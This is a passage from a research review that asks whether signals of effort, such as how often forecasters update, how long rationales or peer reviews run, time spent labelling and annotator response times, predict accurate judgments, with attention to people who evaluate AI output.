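| Distance from the group's consensus | 0.60 |
| Average size of changes | 0.45 |
| Forecasts per question, excluding repeats | −0.32 |
| Score on reasoning tests | −0.27 |
| Number of questions attempted | 0.25 |
| Self-rated conscientiousness | 0.13 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Past accuracy was by far the best predictor, accounting for about 55 per cent of the variance in later error, compared with 10 per cent for the number of forecasts a person made per question. People who rated themselves as experts were no more accurate than anyone else, and people who described themselves as conscientious, a trait that includes being hard-working, were slightly less accurate.

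Effort signals were more useful before any outcomes were known. In models without accuracy data, closeness to the consensus mattered most, followed by how confident a person's first forecasts were, and update frequency also improved the predictions. When the models included a person's accuracy on half of the questions, the size of their updates still helped a little, but update frequency added nothing in one of the two runs. Update frequency is therefore useful mainly when a person has no track record.

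Past accuracy predicts future accuracy less well over longer periods and in other groups. The correlation of 0.74 comes from splitting the same forecasters' questions at random. From one season to the next, the correlations between leaderboard ranks were only 0.37 and 0.44. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA tournament that Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe, accuracy on one set of questions correlated with accuracy on another at 0.36 among 326 volunteers and 0.54 among 547 paid online workers. For newcomers with no record, reasoning tests gave some guidance. Scores on them correlated with accuracy at between 0.15 and 0.20 for the volunteers and about 0.3 for the paid workers.

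Completing an optional training module did seem to help forecasters in that tournament. The correlation between completing it and accuracy was 0.21. Those who completed it may already have been better forecasters, but Atanasov and Himmelstein report that an earlier analysis, which included experimental data, attributed most of the difference to the training itself.

### The length and content of explanations

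Writing a longer rationale is another visible form of effort. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 55,463 forecasts from the 2011–2015 tournament, each with the forecaster's first rationale for that question. They excluded rationales under ten words, many of which were stock phrases. The median length of the rest was 35 words.

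The researchers had GPT-4o score each rationale from 0 to 2 on 60 patterns of reasoning. Some were patterns they expected to find in good forecasts, such as using past cases to estimate how often an event happens. Others were warning signs, such as reducing a complicated situation to a single cause. A statistical model combined the scores into one measure of content, with weights learned from forecasts with known outcomes. They then tested the measure on forecasts not used to set the weights.

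Content predicted accuracy better than length did. The researchers compared each forecast with the median of the preceding 11 forecasts on the same question. For these single forecasts, accuracy had a correlation of 0.19 with the content score and less than 0.01 in absolute value with length. When the researchers averaged each forecaster's scores over a season, the correlations across forecasters were 0.51 for content and 0.24 for length.

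People who wrote more were somewhat better forecasters, but the length of an individual rationale did not predict the accuracy of that forecast. Averaging over many questions removes much of the luck, which raises both season-long correlations. The season measure also rewards updating, while the single-forecast measure uses only first forecasts. People who write at length may simply return to their questions more often.

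Karvetski and colleagues also compared the content score with other signals in 990 forecasters for whom they had accuracy data from the previous season. They reversed the sign for the size of changes, so all the correlations are positive.

| Signal | Correlation with accuracy of a single forecast | Correlation with season-long performance |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
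| Making small changes | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Content of rationales | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Words per rationale | 0.03 | 0.30 |

The content of a rationale predicted the accuracy of a single forecast slightly better than the forecaster's record did, but past accuracy was clearly the better predictor over a whole season. The right-hand column probably overstates how well activity predicts accuracy, because the researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they attempted. An accurate forecaster who answered more questions received a higher score even if their individual forecasts were no better.

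These comparisons don't show how much the content score would add for someone who already knows a forecaster's record. The score has the practical advantage of requiring only one written rationale. It was better at identifying bad forecasts than good ones. Accuracy rose steeply across the lowest-scoring third of rationales but hardly changed across the other two thirds, so a high score does little to distinguish good forecasts from excellent ones.

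Human raters gave far too much weight to length. In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of 5,190 of the rationales without seeing the accompanying probabilities. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with length but only 0.07 with accuracy, while the content score's correlation with accuracy was 0.23. The raters penalised many of the right faults, such as relying on gut feeling, but gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, one of the clearest warning signs.

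The raters did better in a second study, with different forecasters and questions. Their ratings of 42,809 rationales had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, slightly above the content score's 0.16. When the researchers averaged over each forecaster's rationales, the content score again had the higher correlation, at 0.46 against 0.33 for the ratings. These results are some evidence that people can recognise good reasoning. But the raters still favoured longer rationales, so a project that uses their ratings to measure judgment quality will partly measure length.

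### Judgments without feedback or resolution

The number of forecasts per question was the strongest effort signal in the tournament, but it is the hardest to apply to people who evaluate AI output. Most of them never find out whether they were right, and the material in front of them doesn't change. Frequent updaters gained their advantage by collecting news. An annotator who changes a preference label twice has usually just reconsidered the same two answers, and the results for first forecasts give no reason to expect those labels to be better. An evaluator who runs the code or looks up a citation before deciding would be a closer equivalent, because those checks bring in evidence that was not on the screen.

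Forecasters also saw their Brier scores whenever a question closed, and this feedback may have made their effort more productive. Over the two years that Mellers and colleagues studied, the correlation between accuracy and performance on a test of pattern reasoning fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50. Practice may have helped some people make up for lower ability, although the later questions could also have differed in other ways. An annotator who works just as hard without feedback could repeat the same mistake on every item.

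Atanasov and Himmelstein considered tournaments in which some questions take up to a hundred years to resolve. They expect closeness to the consensus to be the best early sign of a forecaster's skill in these tournaments, though they also expect forecasters' behaviour to be useful. But their evidence comes from people who knew their forecasts would eventually be checked against events, and they warn that the patterns may differ when nobody rewards accuracy or when people are held accountable for their process instead. Consensus is also a riskier guide when evaluators share a bias, because the evaluators without that bias will look like the worst judges.

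The content of a rationale may be the easiest of these signals to collect outside forecasting, since many evaluators already write a sentence or two to justify a choice. In the second study, Karvetski and colleagues applied the weights from the original tournament without retraining them, and the weights worked nearly as well. But both studies were about forecasting, and the researchers leave open whether the method would work in other fields. A project with no known outcomes could not estimate its own weights and would have to use the ones from forecasting. Extreme confidence is a warning sign in forecasting, but in a task such as checking arithmetic, an evaluator who has found the error has good reason to be certain.

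## Does time spent on a labelling task predict correct labels?

Forecasters can use extra time to find new information, but people who label images or text usually have everything they need on the screen. Many work through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they earn a few cents per task and can raise their hourly pay by working faster. Researchers have compared time with accuracy in several labelling tasks with known correct labels. Most of this work is at least five years old, so it is better evidence about how people behave than about which labelling jobs still need people.

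### Finding more items

In *Much Ado About Time* (Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016), 674 Mechanical Turk workers completed 6,337 tasks labelling videos of household activities, such as closing a book. The clips lasted about 30 seconds and played at double speed. Workers then read a list of up to 52 questions and ticked a box for everything they had seen.

The researchers measured accuracy as recall and precision. Recall is the share of the activities in a video that the worker ticked. They calculated it from the labels that came with the videos, about 3.7 per video. Precision is the share of ticked activities that were in the video. To measure it, they asked workers in a second task to mark when each activity took place or report that it was absent. A worwho correctly ticks only two of the five activities in a video has a precision of 100 per cent but a recall of 40 per cent.

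Workers who spent longer had slightly higher recall (a correlation of 0.227), but time was almost unrelated to precision (0.036). Time accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in recall and 0.1 per cent in precision. Sigurdsson and colleagues considered even the correlation with recall too weak to act on.

The design of the form probably explains the difference. Workers took about 14 seconds to watch a video and 1.15 seconds to answer each question, so answering all 52 questions took about four times as long as watching the video. The easiest way to save time was to skim the list. Because workers ticked only what they had seen, a question they skipped counted as a "no". Skimming therefore lowers recall but doesn't necessarily lower precision, since a worker who skims may still be right about every box they tick.

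Recall also improves when more people look. If each worker independently finds a share r of the activities, n workers together find 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ of them, so three workers who each find half would together find 87.5 per cent. Real workers probably gain less, because some activities are easy for everyone to miss. Even so, when the researchers asked all the questions at once and combined several workers' answers, they found 76.7 per cent of the activities in 3.8 minutes of work. When they asked one question per viewing, they found 66.7 per cent in 7.1 minutes, with similar precision.

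### A minimum time

In *Integrating Crowdsourcing and Active Learning for Classification of Work-Life Events from Tweets* (Zhao, Prosperi and colleagues, 2020), Mechanical Turk workers decided whether tweets were about someone losing a job. Each assignment contained 12 tweets, including two with known answers, and paid 10 cents. The researchers measured quality as each worker's agreement with gold labels, corrected for chance. The gold labels were based on the consensus of the crowd and an expert, so this measure partly compared workers with one another.

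Quality was significantly lower when workers spent less than 90 seconds on an assignment, but spending more time than that made no difference. The researchers found that clicking through an assignment without thinking about the tweets took an average of 57 seconds over five attempts, so a worker who took 90 seconds had less than three seconds per tweet left for reading and deciding.

These results suggest a threshold pattern, like the one in the cognitive tests that Domingue and colleagues analysed. Many labels made in less than a minimum time are little better than guesses. Above that minimum, the remaining errors mostly come from ambiguous items or gaps in knowledge, which a few more seconds don't fix.

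The threshold pattern only partly fits two other data sets, which Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2015) analysed in *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*. Workers in India and the United States judged whether a web address matched a name in a news article, for one cent per judgment. Very fast workers were typically less accurate, which fits the pattern, but so were very slow ones. Quality rose with time on some items, fell on others and stayed level on the rest. A single minimum time for the whole project would not account for these differences.

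The recorded times ran from when a worker accepted a task to when they submitted it, and Venanzi and colleagues note that some workers accept a task and leave it for later. Poor work among the slowest submissions therefore doesn't show that thinking longer makes labels worse.

### Measuring how much time a task needs

Researchers can measure the minimum time a task needs directly by imposing time limits. In *Measuring Crowdsourcing Effort with Error-Time Curves*, Cheng, Teevan and Bernstein (2015) gave workers ten common kinds of task, such as choosing a category for an image or finding a spelling mistake. They tested each kind with seven time limits and with no limit. When the time ran out, the form stopped accepting answers, and an unfinished answer counted as an error.

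The researchers then plotted the error rate against the time limit and fitted an S-shaped curve. In one example, the error rate was 95 per cent at one second and 10 per cent at about 2.5 seconds. They rescaled the curve to run from 1 to 0, because someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time. They measure the effort a task needs by the area under the rescaled curve, in seconds. If everyone failed with less than two seconds and succeeded with more, the area would be two seconds.

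This measure describes the task, not the effort of any one worker. It can also make a very hard task look easy. If people do badly at every time limit, more time makes little difference, so the area is small.

Error-time curves help explain why recorded time is often a poor predictor of accuracy. Workers with no time limit took an average of 10.9 seconds to find a spelling mistake, although 5.5 seconds was enough to bring the error rate down to 10 per cent. If most workers already take longer than they need, the differences in their times fall on the flat part of the curve. Only people who work far faster than usual fall on the steep part, and they produce the floor in the tweet data.

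Lim, Larson and colleagues (2024) found a similar curve in *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, using photographs of ten dog breeds. They randomly assigned 30 people to see each photograph for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds, then let them answer at their own pace. Extra viewing time made less difference as the limit increased. Everyone had already passed a test on the breeds, so the results may not apply to people still learning the categories.

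### Clicks, scrolling and pauses

The total time spent on a task doesn't show how a worker used it. *Instrumenting the Crowd* (Rzeszotarski and Kittur, 2011) describes a lazy worker who is asked to tag an image, scrolls straight to the text boxes and types two tags without stopping. A conscientious worker looks at the image, types one tag, scrolls back to look again, and then types the second. If the lazy worker also leaves the page open for a minute, both could record the same total time.

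The researchers called their method "task fingerprinting". Their software logged clicks, key presses, scrolling, mouse movements and switches to other windows, and added a marker for every 200 milliseconds without activity. They then trained models on these logs to predict the quality of the work.

In the first test, 21 people ticked the nouns in lists of 40 words. The researchers passed submissions with at least 80 per cent of the words classified correctly. In the second, 52 people wrote tags for images, and two raters decided which submissions were cheating.

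Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018) extended the method in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*. They logged the behavior of 106 workers judging whether web pages were relevant to a search topic, and predicted whether each of 3,984 labels matched an expert's. The table compares their predictions with those of a model that always guesses the more common outcome.

| Prediction | Always guessing the more common outcome | Using behavioural traces |
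|---|---|---|
| Rzeszotarski and Kittur: did the noun list pass? | 63% | 83% with click counts, 78% without |
| Rzeszotarski and Kittur: was the image tagging cheating? | 85% | 93% |
| Goyal and colleagues: was the relevance label correct? | 65.6% | 68.8% |

The noun result overstates how much behaviour reveals about effort, because people answered by clicking. A blank form scored 73 per cent on average, below the pass mark, so a model could identify many failures just from how few boxes someone had ticked. The model without click counts avoids most of this problem, but the researchers tested both models on submissions from people whose other work could be in the training data. People's accuracy was consistent enough that adding their identities raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.33 to 0.89.

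Goyal and colleagues ran a harder test, in which no worker appeared in both the training and test data. Predictions based on traces made only about 9 per cent fewer errors than always guessing the same answer. A decision tree modelled on the 2011 method did worse than that constant guess, at 60.4 per cent. Traces may still be useful for assessing new workers, who have no track record. For workers whose earlier work was available, past accuracy predicted correct labels slightly better than traces did (69.6 against 68.4 per cent), and combining the two gave 70.3 per cent.

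Neither paper reports how well total time alone predicts quality, so they can't show how much the richer traces add. The closest comparison is between two of the models that Goyal and colleagues tested on new workers. One used action counts, total time and the average gaps between actions, and was right 67.9 per cent of the time. The other used only the order of actions, such as a click followed by a scroll, and was right 68.8 per cent of the time. The order of actions was therefore at least as informative as time and counts combined, although the difference of 0.9 points amounts to only about 36 labels.

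Traces predict quality much better when the mouse movements are the work itself. *Clickstream analysis for crowd-based object segmentation with confidence* (Heim, Seitel and colleagues, 2016) studied workers who drew outlines around cars and cats. Its model predicted the quality of an outline from features such as mouse speed, the number of corrections and whether the mouse followed edges in the image. The model accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in quality on a set of car images, even for new workers and new images. When it used only features of the finished outline, its average error about doubled.

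The researchers deliberately let known spammers take part, and crude outlines are easy to tell from careful ones. The model gave a high score to a bad outline in about 2 per cent of cases, and some of these outlines accurately traced the wrong object. Behaviour can therefore indicate careful work even when the worker has misunderstood the task.

### Faster work and repeated labels

A change in pace is also hard to interpret. In *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), crowd workers judged the truthfulness of a series of statements and gave a web address to support each judgment. They took longest over the first two statements, and their pace levelled off after the fourth. They were probably learning the task, so the drop in time doesn't necessarily mean they were trying less hard.

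Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, studied three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The tweets had no independently established correct labels, so the researchers measured agreement between the students. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. But the students sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement held steady, and agreement fell most sharply between the fourth and fifth, after their speed had levelled off.

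The researchers suspected that the annotators had begun labelling without paying attention, because they gave the same label several times in a row more often in later batches. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. This is weak evidence of inattention, because even an annotator who made no mistakes would average runs of about 1.6 if tweets with the final mix of labels arrived in random order. A batch with more neutral tweets would produce longer runs.

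The time between the three annotators' labels for the same tweet was a stronger predictor. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The labelling tool hid their answers from one another, but people working at the same time could still have discussed the tweets. A project that rewarded such agreement might be rewarding people for conferring.

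### Which tasks have a floor or a slope

Whether more time predicts better labels seems to depend on whether a worker can save time by skipping part of the task. *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* (2016) shows the contrast within one project, in which workers labelled either whole images of stained tissue or the cell nuclei in each image. The researchers called workers "trusted" if they got at least 60 per cent of test questions right.

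| Task | Average time, trusted workers | Average time, untrusted workers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling whole images | 32 seconds | 149 seconds |
| Labelling nuclei | 306 seconds | 207 seconds |

The better workers were faster when one label covered the whole image and slower when they had to deal with many nuclei. Breaks may have inflated some of these averages, and different people may have done the two jobs. But the nuclei result resembles the recall result in the video study, since someone who stops early misses things in both tasks. Outlining an object also takes many small steps, and Heim and colleagues describe earlier work in which annotation time predicted outline quality well.

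*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* uses the term "effort-responsive" for tasks in which workers can improve their output by spending more time or effort. Long searches and detailed marking fit this description best, and their accuracy is most likely to rise gradually with time. Short classifications, such as the tweets about job losses, are more likely to require a minimum time, beyond which time may not predict accuracy, or slower workers may do worse because they are distracted or struggling. In the video task, time weakly predicted how many activities a worker found but had almost no relationship to whether a ticked activity was really in the video.

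The same distinction probably applies to people who evaluate AI output. Someone who must list every error in a long answer can save time by skipping paragraphs, so a short time is a reason to suspect missed errors, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the errors they did report are real. Someone who only has to judge whether a short answer is polite may need just a few seconds, and a longer time would be little reason to trust the label more. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked labels that AI had suggested, and their correct and incorrect judgments both took 55 seconds on average.

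## Do peer reviewers who spend longer write better reviews?

Scientific peer review is more like checking expert-level AI work than labelling is. A reviewer reads a long technical manuscript, looks for flaws and advises an editor on whether to publish it. Few people review each manuscript (about four at ICLR, a large machine learning conference), and there is no answer key. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2014 experiment at NeurIPS, another such conference, in which two independent committees reached different decisions on about 25 per cent of the papers. A person checking an AI-written proof or research report works under much the same conditions.

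Reviewers also spend hours on a judgment. Reviews for one public health journal took 2.7 hours on average, according to *Being critical and constructive*, a guide to peer reviewing for librarians. In *Discovery Stack Pilot demonstrates the feasibility and outcomes* (2026), a test of a new review process, reviewers estimated that a full review took them 3.5 hours. Clarivate, the company behind Publons, a website where researchers log their reviews, says a review typically takes around five hours. Journals usually have to rely on such estimates because they can't see how long someone spent reading.

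### Hours spent and editors' ratings

Evans, McNutt and Fletcher (1993), in *The characteristics of peer reviewers who produce good-quality reviews*, studied 201 peer reviewers for the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. An editor who did not know the reviewers' identities rated each review from 1 to 5, and 43 per cent of the reviewers earned a 4 or 5. Reviewers who spent more time tended to write better reviews, but this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other traits. The traits that predicted a good review were being under 40, working at a top institution, being well known to the editor who chose the reviewer, and not knowing who had written the manuscript. Reviewers with all four had an 87 per cent chance of writing a good review, compared with 7 per cent for those with none.

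Time may still matter despite this result. In *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (2007), Callaham and Tercier suggest that younger reviewers may do better partly because they spend more time. If so, adjusting for age would hide some of the benefit of spending longer. A sample of 201 could also be too small to detect a modest effect.

Review time also depends on the manuscript. Clarivate says that reviewers report spending less time on papers that are very poor or very good. A quick review of a very poor paper may be adequate, just as a quick answer to an easy test question is usually right.

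*What makes a good reviewer and a good review for a general medical journal?* (Black et al., 1998) examined reviews of 420 manuscripts at the *BMJ*. Reviewers reported how long they had spent, and editors scored the reviews on seven items and overall. Quality rose with time up to three hours, but not beyond. According to Callaham and Tercier, time had no predictive value in the study's regression analysis. Younger age and training in epidemiology or statistics did predict better ratings from editors, but reviewers' characteristics explained less than a tenth of the variation in quality.

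The three-hour result resembles the minimum time in the study of tweets about job losses. But reviewers chose how long to spend, so a reviewer who needs five hours, perhaps to understand an unfamiliar method, might write a worse review if they stopped after three. *Being critical and constructive* also cites a study in which reviews that took four hours or more were better, so the cut-off probably varies between journals and manuscripts.

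Callaham and Tercier analysed 2,856 reviews by 306 reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and found that academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict quality. Editors have little else to go on when they choose a new reviewer. Given one acceptable review and one unacceptable one, the study's full model would have identified the acceptable one about 52 per cent of the time. The journal had already stopped using reviewers who regularly scored badly, so the differences left to predict were smaller. The study did not examine how long reviewers spent on each review. In a letter responding to it, *Training and Experience of Peer Reviewers* (2007), Kulstad proposed asking them.

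### Errors planted in papers

Editors' ratings depend on what editors think a good review looks like. Researchers can measure quality more objectively by planting errors in a paper and counting how many a reviewer finds. The planted errors work like gold items, which are test questions with known answers.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, ran a trial with 609 *BMJ* reviewers. They disguised three published papers and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each. They randomly assigned the reviewers to a day-long workshop, a self-taught training package, or no training. All the reviewers assessed the first paper. They received the second two to three months after the training and the third about six months later. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study, and the journal did not pay them.

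| Group | Major errors found, second paper (of 9) | Major errors found, third paper (of 9) | Recommended rejecting the second paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| Self-taught package | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about 40 to 50 per cent more major errors than untrained ones, but still missed about two thirds of them. On the third paper, the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for reviewers' performance on the first paper.

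Training did not significantly change how long reviewers reported spending on a review. For the last paper, trained reviewers reported an average of 117 minutes and untrained reviewers 109 (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*). The trained reviewers found more errors on the second paper, probably because they knew better what to look for and not because they spent longer.

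The trial can't show whether extra time would have helped, because nobody assigned reviewers to spend more or less time. Review times varied widely within each group, with a standard deviation of about 70 minutes, but group averages don't show whether slower reviewers found more errors. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the first two but found slightly more errors in it. Practice may have made them faster, or the errors in the third paper may have been easier to spot. Weaker reviewers had also dropped out. Those who reviewed only the first paper found 2.11 major errors in it on average, compared with 2.67 for those who continued.

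An error count can understate what a reviewer noticed, since someone who has found two fatal flaws may see no reason to list the rest. But this can't explain all the misses. In a later analysis of the trial, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) found that more than 60 per cent of reviewers who rejected a paper reported its biased randomisation, the error caught most often, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of those who did not reject the paper. Reviewers in the second group can't have left the error out because they had already found enough to reject the paper.

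The counts were also more reliable than the ratings. Two people counting the errors a review had caught agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement, while two editors rating its quality reached 0.65. The ratings barely reflected the improvement in error detection. On the second paper, editors rated the self-taught group's reviews 0.29 points higher than the untrained group's on a five-point scale, less than the 0.4 points the researchers had set in advance as the smallest difference that would matter to an editor.

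*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1998 study in which editors rated reviews of a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. The ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws the reviewers had reported.

Machine learning reviewers also miss planted errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw. A project that checks long AI-written documents could plant errors in some of them to estimate how often its evaluators miss errors. The estimate would be too low if the planted errors were easier to spot than the AI's own mistakes.

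### Longer reviews and later citations

Any journal can count the words in a review, which is easier than planting errors in a manuscript to test reviewers. *Prevalence of Short Peer Reviews in 3 Leading General Medical Journals* suggests word count as a simple, objective measure of review quality, and notes that researchers have not validated the existing rating scales.

Maddi and Miotti (2023), in *On the peer review reports*, compared the length of reviews with the papers' later citations. They took one review for each of 58,093 papers from Publons. The median review was 300 words long, and about a tenth had no more than 20 words. Below 200 words, length had no significant link with citations. For longer reviews, length had a positive link with citations in eight of nine models, which controlled for the journal's impact factor, the field, the year, funding, open access and international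 collaboration. In the models that used raw citation counts, doubling the length of a review went with 3 to 19 per cent more citations, depending on the model and the range of lengths. In the version published in 2024, the association becomes significant from 947 words. Few reviews are that long, as only about 9 per cent of those in the earlier version exceeded 1,000 words.

Maddi and Miotti's explanation is that reviewers who write longer reviews ask for more changes, which improve the paper and earn it more citations. But an ambitious paper may both give reviewers more to discuss and attract more citations, even if the reviews do nothing to improve it. Citations also measure interest in a paper, and a flawed paper can get many citations.

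The sample has other problems, several of which Maddi and Miotti acknowledge. Reviewers choose whether to add their reviews to Publons and may add only the ones they are proud of. About 74 per cent of the papers in the sample had declared funding, compared with 54 per cent in the wider literature. The researchers reweighted the sample to correct such differences, but reweighting can't correct for reviewers' unrecorded reasons for sharing a review. For most papers the database held only one review, so the other reviews are missing.

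The data also include only accepted papers, so they leave out reviews that found a fatal error and kept a bad paper from being published. Those reviews are among the most useful a reviewer can write. They are also relevant to checking AI output before use, because most of that job is catching bad work.

### Padded reviews

A randomised trial can separate length from content. At NeurIPS 2022, Goldberg and colleagues chose ten reviews of ten papers and wrote a longer version of each without adding anything useful. They repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions as sentences. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 people, all of them reviewers or meta-reviewers of other papers at the conference, to rate either an original or a padded review. (Meta-reviewers oversee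 the reviewers of a paper.)

Raters gave the padded reviews an average score of 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73. They also rated how far they agreed with four statements about the review, on five-point scales.

| Criterion | Advantage of the padded reviews |
|---|---|
| Covers all the required aspects | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback | 0.37 |
| Supports its evaluations well | 0.31 |
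| Shows an adequate understanding of the paper | 0.25 |

Padding had the largest effect on ratings of coverage, perhaps because a review with text in every box looks complete. But raters also thought the padded reviews supported their claims better, even though the padding contained no new evidence.

The trial shows that raters give credit for length itself, so a correlation between reviews' length and their ratings can't establish that longer reviews are better. It doesn't show that length is uninformative in ordinary reviews, because few reviewers triple the length of a review with filler. The raters also knew they were taking part in a study, nothing depended on their scores, and they had not reviewed the papers themselves. Someone who knew the paper well might have noticed the padding.

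The ratings were also noisy. Goldberg and colleagues took pairs of people who had rated the same two reviews and checked whether both had scored the same one higher. Excluding ties, they disagreed in 28 to 32 per cent of comparisons, whereas random scores would produce disagreement in 50 per cent. If there were a correct order and every rater had the same independent chance of finding it, a disagreement rate of 30 per cent would mean that each was right about 82 per cent of the time. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between reviews accounted for only about a third of the variation in meta-reviewers' scores. Some of that third may reflect the reviews' length, because the model cannot separate a bias that raters share from real differences in quality.

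Authors were particularly poor at rating reviews. Among reviews of the same paper that had similar lengths and similar ratings from other people, authors scored those recommending acceptance 1.4 points higher than those recommending rejection.

These results weaken the earlier evidence on time. The 1993 and 1998 studies both measured quality with ratings. If reviewers who spend longer also write more, some of the link between time and rated quality may come from raters' preference for long reviews. Raters in the forecasting tournament favoured longer rationales too. Before a project tests whether effort predicts quality, it needs to check that its measure of quality doesn't simply reward visible effort.

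### Trials of AI help for reviewers

Two recent conference trials changed how reviewers worked, and both show how hard it is to interpret longer reviews. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected about half of some 45,000 reviews for private feedback from an AI system. The system pointed out vague criticisms, unprofessional remarks and questions that the paper already answered, and reviewers could ignore its feedback.

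About 27 per cent of reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews, compared with 9 per cent of the control group. Some revisions were clearly improvements. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on the Llama language model. After feedback from the system that the paper already reported results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

Feedback had a small effect on review length. Reviews grew by 21 words on average in the feedback group and by 7 in the control group, a randomised comparison that puts the effect at 14 words. Among reviewers who revised after feedback, the average increase was 80 words, but this figure does not come from a randomised comparison, because these reviewers chose to revise and people who submitted early were more likely to do so.

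Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89 per cent of the time. The sample included only reviews in which the reviewer had adopted more than 60 per cent of the suggestions. The revised versions were probably also longer, so the preference may partly reflect the same bias as in the padding trial. The result is reasonable evidence that reviewers who follow such advice write more specific comments, but not that they judge papers more accurately.

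In the second trial, at the ICML conference in 2026, Kim and colleagues compared a ban on reviewers using language models with a policy that let them use the models to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Among papers whose authors accepted either policy, the researchers randomly moved 1,686 to the ban and left 15,191 under the permissive policy. In a survey, 22.5 per cent of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model anyway.

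Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7 per cent longer. The area chairs who oversaw them rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, and adjusting for length halved the difference. Papers' average scores, the reviewers' confidence and the final decisions hardly changed. A separate comparison of reviewers of the same papers also found longer reviews under the permissive policy but no difference in rated quality, although its margin of error included a gain of 0.08.

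The ICML survey also suggests that review length may be becoming a worse sign of effort. Among reviewers who used a language model, 76 per cent said it reduced the time they spent, 67 per cent said it reduced their effort, and 76 per cent thought it improved their reviews. These are users' own impressions, but they are consistent with the fact that a model can turn brief notes into full paragraphs with little work from the reviewer. Neither conference trial used papers with planted errors, so neither can show whether the longer reviews caught more mistakes.

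## What does response time reveal about preference labels?

An annotator who takes three times as long as usual to choose between two AI answers may have been unusually careful, so the label deserves more trust than most. But the annotator may instead have found the answers almost equally good, which would make the label close to random. Quick choices are just as ambiguous, since they can come from carelessness or a strong preference.

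Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about quick choices. De Langis and colleagues tracked how annotators read pairs of AI answers, and suggest using abnormally fast reading to flag labels that may be low in quality. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models to treat an annotator's fastest choices as their strongest preferences.

Most recent machine-learning work on response times assumes that a slow choice means the two answers were nearly equal. Response time could then show how strongly someone preferred an answer, which an ordinary preference label doesn't record. If an annotator strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, a reward model can infer that B is better than C, even though nobody compared them.

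### Calculating preference strength

The calculation uses the drift-diffusion model, but positive evidence now favours the first answer, whether or not that answer is right. Drift, v, is how much more the annotator values the first answer than the second, so it is negative when the annotator prefers the second. Caution, a, means the same as before.

If we code a choice of the first answer as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, the mean choice is the share of choices for the first minus the share for the second:

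mean choice = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av)) − 1 / (1 + exp(2av)) = tanh(av)

The model's formula for the mean decision time, (a / v) × tanh(av), contains the same term. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time cancels it:

mean choice / mean time = v / a

If all annotators are equally cautious, this ratio is proportional to the preference gap. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) started much of the recent work that uses this result to learn preferences. The table illustrates the result for annotators with a caution of 1.

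| Preference for the first answer | Share choosing it | Mean choice | Mean time | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (v = 0.5) | 73.1% | 0.462 | 0.924 | 0.5 |
| Strong (v = 2) | 98.2% | 0.964 | 0.482 | 2 |
| Very strong (v = 3) | 99.8% | 0.995 | 0.332 | 3 |

Choices alone barely distinguish a strong preference from a very strong one, though they easily distinguish a weak preference from a strong one. The mean response time differs by almost a third between the last two rows, and 100 judgments of each pair would normally be enough to detect that difference. Response times are therefore most useful when nearly everyone makes the same choice. The 2024 paper gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip almost every product. A quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one, even though the choice is the same.

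The ratio applies to averages, and individual times vary a lot. In the strong-preference row, the standard deviation of decision time is 0.32, about two thirds of the mean. A single quick choice therefore reveals little about how strong the preference was.

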